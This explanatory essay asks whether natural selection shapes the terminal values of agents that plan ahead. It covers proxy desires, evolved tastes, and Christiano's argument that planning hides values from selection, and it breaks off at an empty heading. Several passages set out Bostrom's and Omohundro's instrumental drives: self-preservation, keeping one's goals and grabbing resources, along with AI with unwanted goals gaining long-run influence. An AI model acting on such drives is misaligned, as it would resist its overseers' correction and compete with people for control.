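# Whether evolved values remain stable in agents that compute instrumental strategies

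## The question and the ideas it rests on

Evolutionary theory explains the values of animals by their effects. Animals that wanted food ate, lived longer and bred more, and their young inherited the desire. It is less clear whether this explanation would still work for agents that plan far ahead, and philosophers and economists have argued about it since at least the 1990s. Such an agent, whether a person or a machine, can work out that it must stay alive and gather resources no matter what it ultimately wants. Its ultimate wants may then have little effect on how fast it multiplies, so natural selection may do little to favor some wants over others.

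Suppose three agents begin to settle an empty region at the same time. One wants to fill it with art, another wants to fill it with happy people, and the third wants as many copies of itself as the region will hold. All three understand that an agent that dies or is crowded out gets nothing it wants. So each begins by securing its own survival, collecting materials and energy, and building successors that will do the same further out. A distant observer would see three spreading settlements full of mines and workshops, and for a long while might be unable to tell which one belonged to the art lover. Natural selection depends only on how many of each kind there are and how fast they multiply, both of which the observer could count. If the settlements grow equally fast, selection favours none of the three goals. If the founders' goals make even a slight difference to the speed of growth, one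 kind of founder will eventually hold most of the territory.

In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an internet mailing list, Hanson (1997) asked whether our descendants will want what we want or whether evolutionary pressure will change the mix of values among them. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) observed that a civilisation can get more of whatever it values by colonising space than by staying at home, which is how all three settlers reason. He also listed "maximal reproduction" among the basic values that might dominate the far future, and left open whether there are Darwinian grounds for expecting it to win against competitors. Hanson later argued in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that people who are content to pursue other aims must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. The opposing view is that a planner can put reproduction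 first as a means to some other goal.

### Values and strategies

A *terminal value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental strategy* is a course of action the agent chooses because it serves some other end. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, illustrates the difference with a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin and he wants her to live, and English uses the same verb for both. But if he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her, because he would want her to live whatever he believed about penicillin.

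A standard formula from decision theory keeps the two apart. The agent gives each possible outcome *o* a utility U(*o*), and for each available action *a* it has beliefs P(*o* | *a*) about how likely each outcome is. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*.

Yudkowsky assigns a utility of 1 to the sister living and 0 to her dying. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so these are also the expected utilities of the two choices, and her brother gives her penicillin. His utility function, U, contains his terminal values. It has no separate entry for the instrumental value of penicillin, which he derives using P, his beliefs about what leads to what. If those beliefs were reversed, his choice would reverse too, but U would stay the same.

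Two agents with quite different utilities can therefore choose the same action, and two agents with the same utilities can choose differently because they disagree about the facts. This matters for evolution because U and P affect who survives only through the actions they lead to.

An agent may reliably do something only because it leads to something else the agent wants. *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of air travellers, who all have tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets. Yudkowsky similarly argues that an agent that valued only leaving descendants would still eat, because eating leads to descendants. It would not need a separate desire to eat, just as drivers don't need a terminal value for opening doors to get into their cars.

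That reply assumes a *long-term planner*, an agent that can work out which present actions best serve its values over a long future. Humans do this some of the time, and most animals hardly do it at all.

### Fitness, heredity and selection

Biologists and philosophers often summarize natural selection as a short list of conditions. According to *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), the most cited list comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. These lists share a core of variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* uses wolves as an example. Some wolves have longer legs than others. Their long legs let them catch prey they would otherwise miss, so genes for long legs multiply. If this cycle repeats often enough, the whole population has longer legs.

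*Fitness* is the expected rate at which a type of agent leaves copies or descendants, compared with its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory in 1864 as the survival of the fittest. That slogan would be empty if "fittest" meant only "those that survived", so fitness is defined by the expected rate rather than the actual outcome. A long-legged wolf that lightning kills as a yearling was unlucky, but no less fit than its littermates.

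*Heredity* is the tendency of offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. If long-legged wolves had pups with legs of random length, the hunting advantage would be lost with each generation. Likewise, if an art lover's successors wanted things at random, their predecessor's success would not make the love of art more common.

*Selection* happens when inherited differences cause differences in reproduction. Small differences can have large effects because they compound. Suppose type A multiplies by a factor *w*A in each generation and type B by *w*B. After *t* generations, the ratio of A to B is the starting ratio times (*w*A/*w*B)^*t*. A one per cent advantage sustained for 700 generations multiplies the ratio about a thousandfold. If the two types differ but reproduce equally fast, the ratio changes only by chance, and biologists call the difference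 selectively neutral.

Accidents can look like selection, though. If a rockfall buries most of the short-legged wolves in a valley, long legs become more common there, but leg length didn't cause the change. This is *random drift*, a change in how common a type is that is due to chance rather than fitness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, unequal reproduction is therefore not enough for selection, because the trait has to cause the difference in reproduction.

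A lasting and reliable increase in a trait need not mean that the trait was useful. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this with a child's toy, which *From Toys to Games* describes as a stack of four platforms whose holes get narrower from top to bottom. The toy contains balls of various sizes and colours, and when it is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, the bottom fills with green balls every time, although their colour played no part in getting them there.

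An agent's values might work like the size of the balls or like their colour. If the art lover expands more slowly than its neighbours because it keeps stopping to make art, its love of art acts like size, and selection works against it. If the art lover instead happens to have better engines, its successors will spread, and love of art will spread with the engines, as green does in the toy. If wanting art neither affects growth nor goes together with anything that does, chance will determine how much of the region ends up as art.

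### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

The suggestion that planners' values could be like colour rests on two theses about intelligent agents. The best-known statement of both is *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and "final goal" to mean what this report calls a terminal value.

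Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. An agent could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

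The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely to exist. Bostrom would not be surprised if evolution had led an intelligent alien to care about food, injury, predators and protecting its young, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these. The thesis therefore leaves open that selection might favour some combinations of intelligence and goals and eliminate others.

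The *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns means. Some instrumental values, in Bostrom's wording, raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He discusses survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The case for resources is stronger than it first looks. Even an agent that cared only about what happens on its home planet would have reason to harvest material elsewhere, because it could use the surplus to defend the planet and to compute better ways of running it. (Stephen Omohundro had earlier described similar tendencies as "basic AI drives". Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looks for weaknesses in the whole account, so neither thesis is beyond dispute.)

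The convergence is a tendency with exceptions. Somebody who treasures a particular oak tree will not cut it down for timber, however useful timber is for most other purposes. Agents with different goals also still have different plans. *Instrumental convergence* points out that the best plans for making diamonds and for making paperclips would probably both involve moving energy efficiently, but would still differ. The thesis does not settle whether the remaining differences affect growth, and a difference of one per cent is enough to matter.

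The theory of convergent strategies is least developed for competing agents, which is where it would be most useful, because selection between values requires rivals. Bostrom works out the argument for unlimited expansion mainly for an agent with no serious rivals. Where agents compete, he notes, a latecomer may find the territory taken, and other powerful agents raise strategic complications that nobody yet fully understands.

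### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

If selection stops affecting what planners want, their values could be called arbitrary in two senses. The first is that selection no longer determines which values an agent has. Art lovers then do as well as anyone else, and if they fill a region, we can infer something about who got there first but not about which values work. The second is that values keep changing at random, so that the art lover's successors want music, their successors want pyramids, and so on indefinitely.

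A value can remain stable even when selection does not act on it. A password is an arbitrary choice, since thousands of other strings would protect the account equally well, but it stays the same until someone changes it. Values also need something to change them, such as an error in copying, a persuasive neighbour or second thoughts. If an error does produce a new value, and that value does not lower the agent's rate of reproduction, selection will not remove it. The absence of selection therefore affects how long changes last, but not how often they arise.

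The term "random drift" adds to the confusion because it suggests that agents change their minds. Suppose there are ten settlements of art lovers and ten of copy makers, and a storm destroys seven of the art lovers' settlements. The art lovers' share of settlements falls from a half to less than a quarter, even though no agent has changed its mind.

### Stable agents and stable populations

A population's values can remain stable while every member's values change. Hanson's message summarises work by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart on *patience*, which means weighting outcomes in the far future nearly as much as outcomes now. They tried to infer how much patience evolution would have favoured at each age in tribal conditions, and found that young men should discount the future heavily, unlike children and men over 35. A man who follows this pattern changes his attitude to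 the future twice in his life, but the overall patience of a tribe of such men stays the same if its mix of ages is steady.

The reverse is just as possible. Each of the three settlers might keep the same wants for a million years, and the balance of values in the region could still change completely because one of them multiplied faster. An agent's type could die out even if the agent preserved its own values perfectly.

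People sometimes accept a change in their final values that they can foresee. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. For programs that can duplicate themselves and swap memories and skills, it is harder to distinguish one agent from a lineage of agents. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it would make more sense to count "teleological threads", sequences of processes that share the same final values, than to count bodies or personalities. If agents are counted this way, keeping the same final values is a large part of what survival means.

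### From values to copies

Selection can reach a value only through a chain of causes, and the art lover can serve to trace it.

The agent's love of art first has to affect its plans. It may not, if every agent's best plan is to expand first and enjoy the results later. Or the art lover may stop expanding sooner than the copy maker, because at some point it has enough room for its galleries.

The art lover's plans must then affect *reproduction*. Two settlers may favour different ship designs and still spread at the same speed. But a seemingly trivial difference may decide who reaches the next star first, and neighbours who can guess what the art lover is planning may treat it better or worse as a result.

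The last idea is *copying*. The art lover's successors have to want art as well. *Copying fidelity* is the probability that a successor has the same values as its source, and it needs to be very high over long lineages. At 99 per cent fidelity per copy, a line of a hundred successive copies has only about a 37 per cent chance of keeping the same values throughout.

The effect of a break in this chain depends on where it occurs. If values don't affect plans, or plans don't affect reproduction, selection does not act on the values, though they may still remain unchanged for a long time. If copying is unreliable, values change whether or not selection acts on them. If the chain is intact, selection can change values, but it can also keep them stable by eliminating every successor that departs from a value that already works well.

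## Why evolution gave animals many desires and not one

No known animal wants only to leave descendants. Animals want food when they are hungry and sex when a mate is near, and people also want status, company and a pleasant view. People want many of these things as ends, and pursue them even when no child will result. Selection acts on values through the number of descendants an animal leaves, so wanting only descendants might seem ideal. An animal with that single desire would eat and court mates only as a means to it, and would stop doing either once it no longer led to offspring.

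According to economists who study the origin of preferences, evolution gave animals many desires because animals often don't know what leads to more descendants. An animal that wanted only descendants would have to judge this correctly, and it often couldn't. A *proxy desire* is an evolved desire for something, such as food, that usually led to more descendants in the past. An animal with a proxy desire for food can eat at the right times without knowing how food affects its number of offspring.

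### When a taste beats a calculation

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, made this argument precise with a model of an agent that makes a single choice. The agent can accept an option or reject it. We can think of the option as a meal, and of success as living long enough to reproduce. If the agent eats, it succeeds with probability *p*, and if it goes without, it succeeds with probability *q*. Both probabilities can vary, since a jealous rival may be guarding the food, or a drought may make it dangerous to skip a meal. The true benefit of eating is the difference between them:

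Δ = *p* − *q*.

An agent that knew Δ, the benefit of eating, would eat whenever Δ was above zero. This agent has only a clue about *p* and a clue about *q*. It estimates each probability from its clue, then subtracts its estimate of *q* from its estimate of *p* to get δ, its estimate of the benefit.

The agent values success at 1 and failure at 0. It may also value eating for its own sake, by an amount *y*, which is then a terminal value alongside success. The agent eats when

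*y* + δ > 0.

If *y* is zero, the agent eats only when it believes that eating will help it succeed. If *y* is 0.2, it likes food enough to eat even when it thinks the meal will lower its chance of success, as long as it expects a drop of less than 20 percentage points. If *y* is negative, the agent dislikes food.

Suppose agents inherit *y* from their parents, and *y* varies among them. To find out which *y* will spread, we need only look at borderline cases, in which δ equals −*y* and the agent could go either way. If eating would help on average in those cases, an agent with a slightly larger *y* would eat and succeed more often. If eating would do harm on average, an agent with a slightly smaller *y* would do better. Neither change helps if the average benefit in the borderline cases is exactly zero, so the best *y* satisfies

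E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0.

The left side is the average true benefit over all the occasions when the agent's estimate is −*y*. (Samuelson and Swinkels assume that this average never falls as the estimate rises, so small inherited changes in *y* can lead to the best value step by step.)

One of their examples has simple numbers. The agent can see *p* perfectly, and *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of success without the meal, *q*, is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this. Its clue about *q* is pure noise, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it takes the clue at face value. When its estimate of the benefit comes out at *t*, the average value of *p* is 1/2 + *t*/2. Subtracting the true *q* gives

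E{Δ | δ = *t*} = 1/2 + *t*/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 + *t*/2.

An agent with no taste for food is undecided about eating when *t* = 0. On those occasions eating would raise its chance of success by 1/6 on average, so it is too reluctant to eat. An agent with taste *y* is undecided when *t* = −*y*, and eating then changes its chance of success by 1/6 − *y*/2 on average. The best taste makes this change zero, so *y* = 1/3.

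Under the same assumptions, an agent that wants only success succeeds 50 per cent of the time. An agent that also has a taste of 1/3 for food succeeds about 52.5 per cent of the time, and one that knew the true *q* would succeed about 55.6 per cent of the time. So the taste makes up a little under half of the loss from not knowing *q*. If every successful agent leaves the same number of young, agents with the taste have an advantage of about five per cent per generation.

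Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution supplies tastes, rather than knowledge that would produce the same behavior, because tastes are much easier to adjust. Random mutation can make some animals like carrots a little more and others a little less, and the ones that eat the right amount will leave more young, however complicated the chemistry is. An inborn understanding of how vitamin A affects the body, and how those effects change the number of births, would require far more trial and error. The model represents this limit by making the agent interpret every clue by the same rule. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any animal's rules must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it faces.

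The strength of a desire therefore need not match how much good its object does. If an animal likes sex and knows how to get it, it needs no separate desire for courtship. A desire can also be very strong where an animal's own judgement is of little use. Suppose E{Δ | δ = *t*} = *a* + *bt*, where *b* measures how closely the true benefit follows the agent's estimate. The best strength of desire, *y*, is then *a*/*b*, so with *a* fixed, halving *b* doubles the desire. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example. People rarely have good evidence that they should stop blinking, and the urge to blink overwhelms them within seconds.

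Their comparison of snakes and mushrooms applies similar reasoning to fear. In it, each walk through a swamp full of poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the walker notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but most people who misjudge it get a warning and stop eating it. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning and will keep crossing it until a snake bites. An inborn fear that persists despite reassurance is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

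A desire may also need to be stronger in some settings than in others. Hunters can learn a good deal about this season's dangers, but they can't rule out a famine next year, however many good years they have had. So they should trust their own judgement more about whether to go hunting than about whether to eat meat already in front of them. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's numerical examples, two options have the same average benefit, but the best *y* is 3/8 for the option close at hand and 1/8 for the other. If leaving visible food uneaten feels bad, that feeling provides the extra push to eat, and it also makes people prefer to keep tempting food such as cashews out of sight in the pantry.

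### An agent that needs no tastes

The most important special case for planners is an agent that reads its evidence correctly, so that whenever it estimates a benefit of *t*, the true benefit is *t* on average. The best *y* is then zero, which means the agent should want only success. It will still make mistakes when its evidence happens to mislead it, but a taste for food would not reduce them. In fact, the agent's estimates need to be right on average only in borderline cases, because *y* = 0 is best whenever E{Δ | δ = 0} = 0.

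In this model, a proxy desire is useful only because it makes up for poor judgement. If descendants became much better at working out what leads to reproduction, selection could favour those who wanted only that. Hanson forecasts that our descendants will come to value reproduction directly.

A leftover taste might reduce such agents' success very little, however. An agent whose estimates are accurate and spread evenly between −1 and 1, but which still has a taste for food of 0.1, would eat when it shouldn't on 5 per cent of occasions. It would lose 5 percentage points of success on average each time, which is an average loss of a quarter of one percentage point across all occasions. With a taste five times as strong, the loss would be 25 times as large. Selection would therefore remove strong tastes quickly but might take a very long time to remove mild ones. The model also includes only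 one choice, so an agent that loves food can't skip a meal today to have more meals later, as a long-term planner would.

### What one lifetime cannot teach

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why an animal would be bad at learning from experience which foods and mates lead to more offspring. In a population of constant size, each couple has on average two offspring that survive to replace them, so few animals see enough births to tell a slightly better diet from a slightly worse one.

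In one example, an animal chooses between two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 5/3. Option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3, for an average of 4/3. An animal with no inborn preference tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring. If they tie, it picks one at random.

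The animal sees A do better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two options tie with probability 4/9, in which case it chooses A half the time. It therefore commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and picks the worse option a third of the time. Its committed choice yields 14/9 offspring on average, or about 1.56. An animal born preferring A averages 5/3, about 1.67, while one born preferring B averages 4/3, about 1.33.

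An inborn preference is better than experimenting only if it is the right preference. A newborn animal can't check this, but its preference is probably right, because lines that preferred A have grown faster than lines that preferred B for many generations. If the environment changed so that the yields of A and B were swapped, the inborn preference for A would yield 4/3, and an animal that experimented would do better.

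Experience is much more useful for questions about current local conditions. Robson and Robalino also describe a forager choosing among several foods and several places to look for them. The forager can observe which places are good this season, but such facts change too quickly for selection to build them in. Selection can build in the value of a mixed diet because that value stays the same for long enough. In their model, the forager does as well as possible if it inherits the right tastes and works out for itself where to go and how to divide its time.

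Some economists compare this arrangement to the relation between a firm's owner and a manager who knows more about its daily business. The comparison is a metaphor, since natural selection has no knowledge and makes no plans. The information they attribute to "Nature" is the effect of many generations of unequal reproduction on inherited tastes.

### How strong a desire should be

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, derived a formula for how much weight the inherited information should get. Suppose there is a right amount of some food to eat, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from it. Two independent estimates of the right amount exist. One, *s*, is implicit in the animal's inherited tastes, and has an error variance *v*s. The other, *t*, comes from the animal's own observations and has an error variance *v*t. The best amount to eat is a weighted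 average of the two:

*x* = λ*s* + (1 − λ)*t*, where λ = (1/*v*s) / (1/*v*s + 1/*v*t).

The more precise estimate gets more weight. But the animal does not know *s* as a fact and cannot calculate this average. It will still choose the right *x* if it maximises

utility = fitness − (*v*t/*v*s)(*x* − *s*)²,

using only its own estimate to predict its fitness. The second term is a taste. It makes the animal dislike eating amounts far from *s*, and its strength is the ratio of the two error variances. If the animal's own estimate is as good as the inherited one, the ratio is 1. If its own estimate has nine times the variance, the taste is nine times as strong, and λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If its own information is perfect, the taste disappears, just as *y* does for Samuelson and Swinkels's accurate agent.

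In a revised version, Rayo and Robson (2013) contrast this result with the common view that we want things in proportion to how much they contribute to fitness. On their account, the strength of a preference depends on how little the individual knows about the preferred thing's effect on fitness. Food would then be intensely desirable because a hungry animal has little idea how much food contributes to its fitness, and not simply because the contribution is large.

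Rayo and Robson illustrate the point with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers there have to cross so many rivers that rivers pose a greater total danger than polar bears, but hikers worry more about bears. They suggest that people seldom have a good reason to approach a large carnivore and often have a good reason to cross a river, so people's own judgement deserves more weight at the river. The anecdote also fits other explanations, such as the greater horror of being eaten. The mathematics establishes that ignorance could produce proxy desires of this kind, but deciding how much of real animals' psychology arose that way takes evidence about those animals.

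### Appetites in a changed world

Evolutionary psychologists describe animals as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature, such as an eye or a liking for salt, that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Someone salts an egg because it tastes better that way, not to have more grandchildren, and the salt would taste just as good to a person who could not have children. Past selection explains why people like salt, but the liking itself produces the behaviour.

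The difference between having many desires and having the single aim of leaving descendants shows when surroundings change faster than inherited desires can. Sugar used to be scarce and came mostly in fruit, so a liking for it helped people stay alive. Shops now sell sweet food cheaply at all hours, and many people eat enough of it to damage their health. Someone whose only aim was to leave descendants would stop at the point of harm. But people like sugar for its taste, which gives no indication of how eating it will affect their number of grandchildren.

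Samuelson and Swinkels's example can be adapted to show how an inherited desire can do harm when conditions change. In the original, an agent that went without the meal succeeded a third of the time, and the best taste for food, *y*, was 1/3. Suppose life becomes safer, and an agent that goes without the meal now succeeds two thirds of the time. The best *y* is now −1/3, a mild distaste, but the agent still has its ancestors' taste of 1/3, which now adds to its mistakes instead of correcting them. It succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, while an agent with no taste for food would succeed about 67 per cent of the time.

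For most of human history, wanting sex was enough to produce children, whether or not anyone wanted them. Contraception can completely separate the two, since people can satisfy their desire for sex without having a child, and the desire does not fade when they do. Rayo and Robson point out that fertility fell as incomes rose during the demographic transition (the shift to smaller families that came with modern economic growth). They take this as a sign that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more.

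But contraception does not always reduce the number of descendants. *From fitness to utility*, by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, discusses the long gaps between births among the !Kung, foragers of southern Africa. A mother who is often on the move cannot care for a second child until the first can travel unaided, so a longer gap can leave her with more surviving children. A couple in a city might likewise use contraception to raise two children well instead of five badly. Mismatch is clear when people could raise more children successfully, know this, and prefer to do something else.

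Some critics think that the contrast between executing adaptations and maximising fitness confuses two levels of explanation. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it tries to win. They argue that an animal likewise pursues fitness as best it can by executing its adaptations, and fails when it misjudges an unfamiliar world. But the two cases differ in how the agent responds to new information. A chess program evaluates moves by whether they lead to winning positions, so it will choose another opening if it finds that its usual one loses. People who learn exactly how contraception works do not lose interest in sex with contraception. They know that it will not produce a child, so their behaviour cannot be a mistaken attempt to have one.

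### Short leashes and long leashes

Proxy desires control behaviour more loosely than fixed reflexes do. The biologist E. O. Wilson claimed that genes always keep culture on a leash, and the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich applies the image to the mind in *The Robot's Rebellion*. Genes keep a simple organism such as a bacterium on a short leash, specifying almost exactly how it will respond to each condition it meets. Larger and longer-lived animals meet too many conditions for this to work, so their genes supply general goals and a flexible intelligence for pursuing them. Stanovich compares the two kinds of control to driving a car and sending a robot explorer to Mars. A driver can correct the steering at every moment, but signals take so long to reach Mars that engineers must give the robot general goals and let it work out its own movements.

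Humans have both kinds of control. Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion* explains that Stanovich distinguishes a set of fast, automatic systems from a slower "analytic system" that can handle problems no reflex fits. The automatic systems usually serve a person's interests by doing what helped their ancestors' genes to spread. But they produce the same response even when it goes against the person's interests, as when someone wants a third slice of cake. The analytic system lets people notice the conflict and override the response.

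Stanovich calls such overriding a rebellion against the genes, but people need some basis for deciding what to do instead. Someone who refuses cake to look attractive is using one evolved desire to restrain another. If they refuse it because of a religious fast, they have learned the aim from other people, and customs can spread for reasons that have little to do with the good of those who follow them. Stanovich recognises both difficulties. Looking back on the book in *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, in the newsletter Beautiful Minds, he describes both genes and acquired ideas as having goals lodged in the automatic part of the mind, where "goals" is again a metaphor for whatever would help them spread. To pursue their own goals, people have to imagine wanting something different and then examine their present desires critically.

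A long leash therefore lets an animal choose how to satisfy its desires before it lets the animal choose what to desire. A forager who invents a fish trap, for example, has found a new way to satisfy an appetite he already had. Reflecting on the appetite itself takes a further ability, which humans have to some degree. Such reflection can lead people to many different conclusions, and nothing in Stanovich's account implies that they will end up wanting descendants.

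### Desires that people learn

In the economists' models, each individual inherits tastes and keeps them for life. Sterelny argues that people also learn what to want. He gave up sugar in tea and coffee for his health, and now he no longer wants it. People who become vegetarians on moral grounds often miss meat at first and later find it disgusting. Foods that one culture prizes are taboo in another, and people often want things because others have them.

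Sterelny criticises models of people as rational pursuers of wealth or fitness in general, but his criticism also affects these accounts of evolved tastes. If people can acquire tastes from neighbours or advertisements, selection on inherited tastes gives us little reason to expect the acquired ones to be a good guide to reproduction.

Experience will not necessarily correct a value that harms reproduction. Someone with a false belief about where fish live will come home hungry, which is a reason to revise the belief. But a person who values an activity that leads to fewer children can succeed at it completely and notice nothing wrong. Sterelny concludes that no process within a lifetime systematically causes people to unlearn such values.

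In small traditional societies, he suggests, the correction happened across generations. Children learned most of their values from parents and close associates, so families with harmful values left fewer people to pass them on. Groups with harmful customs may also have died out, although how much selection between groups mattered in human evolution is controversial. In mass societies people learn from a far wider range of others, which weakens both processes. People are still good at getting what they want, but getting it is less likely to leave them with descendants.

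Part of this fits the economists' account, because imitation can be a response to ignorance. Rayo and Robson extend their model to two individuals who face the same conditions and choose one after the other. The second sees the first's choice but not the information behind it. In a simple case, the best utility function for the second includes a penalty for departing from the first's choice, because that choice carries information. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn one when they see another monkey act afraid. Monkeys are much harder to teach to fear flowers in the same way, so what they learn from others depends on what they inherit.

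Sterelny's contrast between beliefs and values also resembles the economists' starting point, which is that an animal learns a good deal in its lifetime about how to get food but very little about how food affects its descendants.

The reply covers only some kinds of learning. Copying is useful in the model because both individuals face the same circumstances and the first one's choice is a good guide to fitness. These assumptions roughly hold for a hunter who imitates a successful uncle, but both may fail for a teenager who imitates a film star. The models therefore explain why people have many desires, and why they are ready to adopt new ones, better than they explain which desires a particular adult will have.

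Sterelny and the philosopher and economist Don Ross disagree about how long such learned desires can last. Ross holds that fitness must count in the long run, and that values which reduce it will eventually disappear from the population. Sterelny thinks that in a mass society nothing removes such values, except perhaps in extreme cases.

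## How planning can hide differences in values from selection

Ross's view that fitness counts in the long run applies to values that lower fitness. But a long-term planner's values may not lower its fitness, even if they have little or nothing to do with reproduction. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argued this in a 2013 blog post. *Should we expect the future to be good?* (Crawford, 2024) criticised each premise of his argument.

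Christiano argued that anyone who cares about the future has the same reasons as the three settlers to stay alive, gather resources and hold off rivals. He was replying to people who expect competition to strip away empathy until only self-interest and skilful manipulation remain, and he thought they had misread evolution. If an altruist starts by making people happy, a copy maker will expand unchecked and soon own nearly everything. So the altruist should first gather resources as fast as the copy maker, or join with others to stop the copy maker's expansion, and spend its own share on happy people later. The copy maker then gains no advantage over the altruist from wanting copies for their own sake.

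He concluded that if humans ever build machines or organisations that can expand simply because expansion is useful to them, natural selection should not favour some of them over others because of their values. His one exception was patience, since an agent that cares little about the far future has little reason to prepare for it.

Christiano gave two reasons why nothing in the history of life looks like this. The first is that animals do not reason backwards from distant goals, so what they want largely determines what they do. Selection can therefore act on differences in what they want. Christiano thought human organisations were similar, because those that value growth for its own sake grow aggressively, while others find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising what they stand for.

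The second reason is that humans cannot copy their values into their children. A perfect planner would want descendants who shared its values. Even a planner who prized diversity would want its children to prize it too, or the diversity might last only one generation. But someone who has ten children to spread a cause may leave ten people who are indifferent to it. Foundations have a similar problem because they can grow only by hiring, and new staff bring the values of the population they come from. Christiano expected machines to remove this obstacle if they could set their successors' values directly, though that depends on how accurately they can copy those values.

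For these reasons, the past is a poor guide to what planners would do. They also mean that the argument has no historical case to support it and depends on its logic alone.

### From equal plans to equal fitness

Write *v* for an agent's terminal value and *a*\*(*v*) for the plan that serves that value best. Let *w*(*a*) be the factor by which an agent following plan *a* multiplies in each generation. The fitness of an agent with value *v* is then

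*w*(*a*\*(*v*)).

The value affects fitness only through the plan. Now suppose that agents with value *v* make up a share *x* of the population. One generation later their share is

*x*′ = *x* × *w*(*a*\*(*v*)) / *w̄*,

where *w̄* is the average growth factor of the whole population. (This is a generation-by-generation form of the replicator equation, which Crawford borrows from evolutionary game theory.) If every value leads to the same plan, every type has the same growth factor, and the average is equal to it too. The fraction is then 1 for every type, and all the shares stay where they were. Selection has nothing to act on, however much the agents disagree about what matters.

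Differences in values can stay hidden from selection even when they lead to different plans, as long as those plans produce equal growth. One reader of *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay on which values would favour expansion into space, suggested that if engines become good enough, a civilisation with a mild wish to expand and one with an overwhelming wish would both spread at close to the speed of light.

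Christiano later used a condition of this looser kind in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that, for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence that its owner can later use for whatever they want. The humans' strategy can differ from the AI's as long as it works about as well.

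In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that humans might not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano worried that people might not care about the long run, or might hand their resources to an AI that merely seemed like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai's objection is about ability, but a difference in ability can still change which values become common. If the best planners all happen to love art, love of art will spread with their skill, just as Sober's toy selects green balls because the smallest balls are green. The neutrality argument therefore applies only when the agents being compared plan equally well.

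### A fortune to spend in period 500

Suppose the art lover, the altruist and the copy maker each start with one unit of resources. Investments grow by 2 per cent per period without risk, and each agent cares only about what it can spend in period 500.

A unit invested at the start grows to 1.02^500 units, or about 20,000, by period 500. If the art lover spent that unit on a statue straight away, it would give up about 20,000 units' worth of art in period 500 for a statue that is worth nothing by its own standards. It would give up about seven final units by spending one in period 400, and slightly more than one by spending it in period 499. The altruist and the copy maker face the same trade-off, so all three reinvest everything. Their resources grow about 20,000-fold, and each owns a third of the total throughout. In period 500, the art lover buys art, the altruist supports happy people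 and the copy maker builds copies of itself.

The three plans are the same because each agent's utility rises with the amount it can spend in period 500. The utilities may rise at different rates. For instance, the art lover may care much less about its thousandth gallery than about its first, but it still prefers more to less. The plan that yields the most resources is therefore best for all three agents.

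The agents would no longer agree if investments were risky. Suppose that, just before period 500, each agent can take a gamble that is equally likely to triple its resources or destroy them. The copy maker will accept if it simply counts copies, because the gamble multiplies the expected number of copies by 1.5. An art lover whose utility is the square root of its resources will refuse, because the gamble would multiply its expected utility by only about 0.87. Agents that all prefer more resources to fewer will agree on safe investments, but to agree on risky ones they must also agree on how much better it is to have more.

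The agreement also ends once the agents start spending. Copies of the copy maker can gather more resources, while statues do not produce more statues. After period 500 the three types may therefore grow at very different speeds, and selection can act on the difference. Planning protects the art lover's values from selection only while the art lover puts off making art. An agent with no fixed date for spending might never make any art, because waiting one more period always leaves it with 2 per cent more to spend.

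A real agent probably could not postpone acting on everything it cares about. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* reports an argument by Carl Shulman that agents who want as many people as possible to lead rich, happy lives would be nearly as prone to expand as "Locusts", who want only to expand. There could still be a small difference in growth, and whether it matters depends on how many agents there are.

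### How chance acts on neutral values

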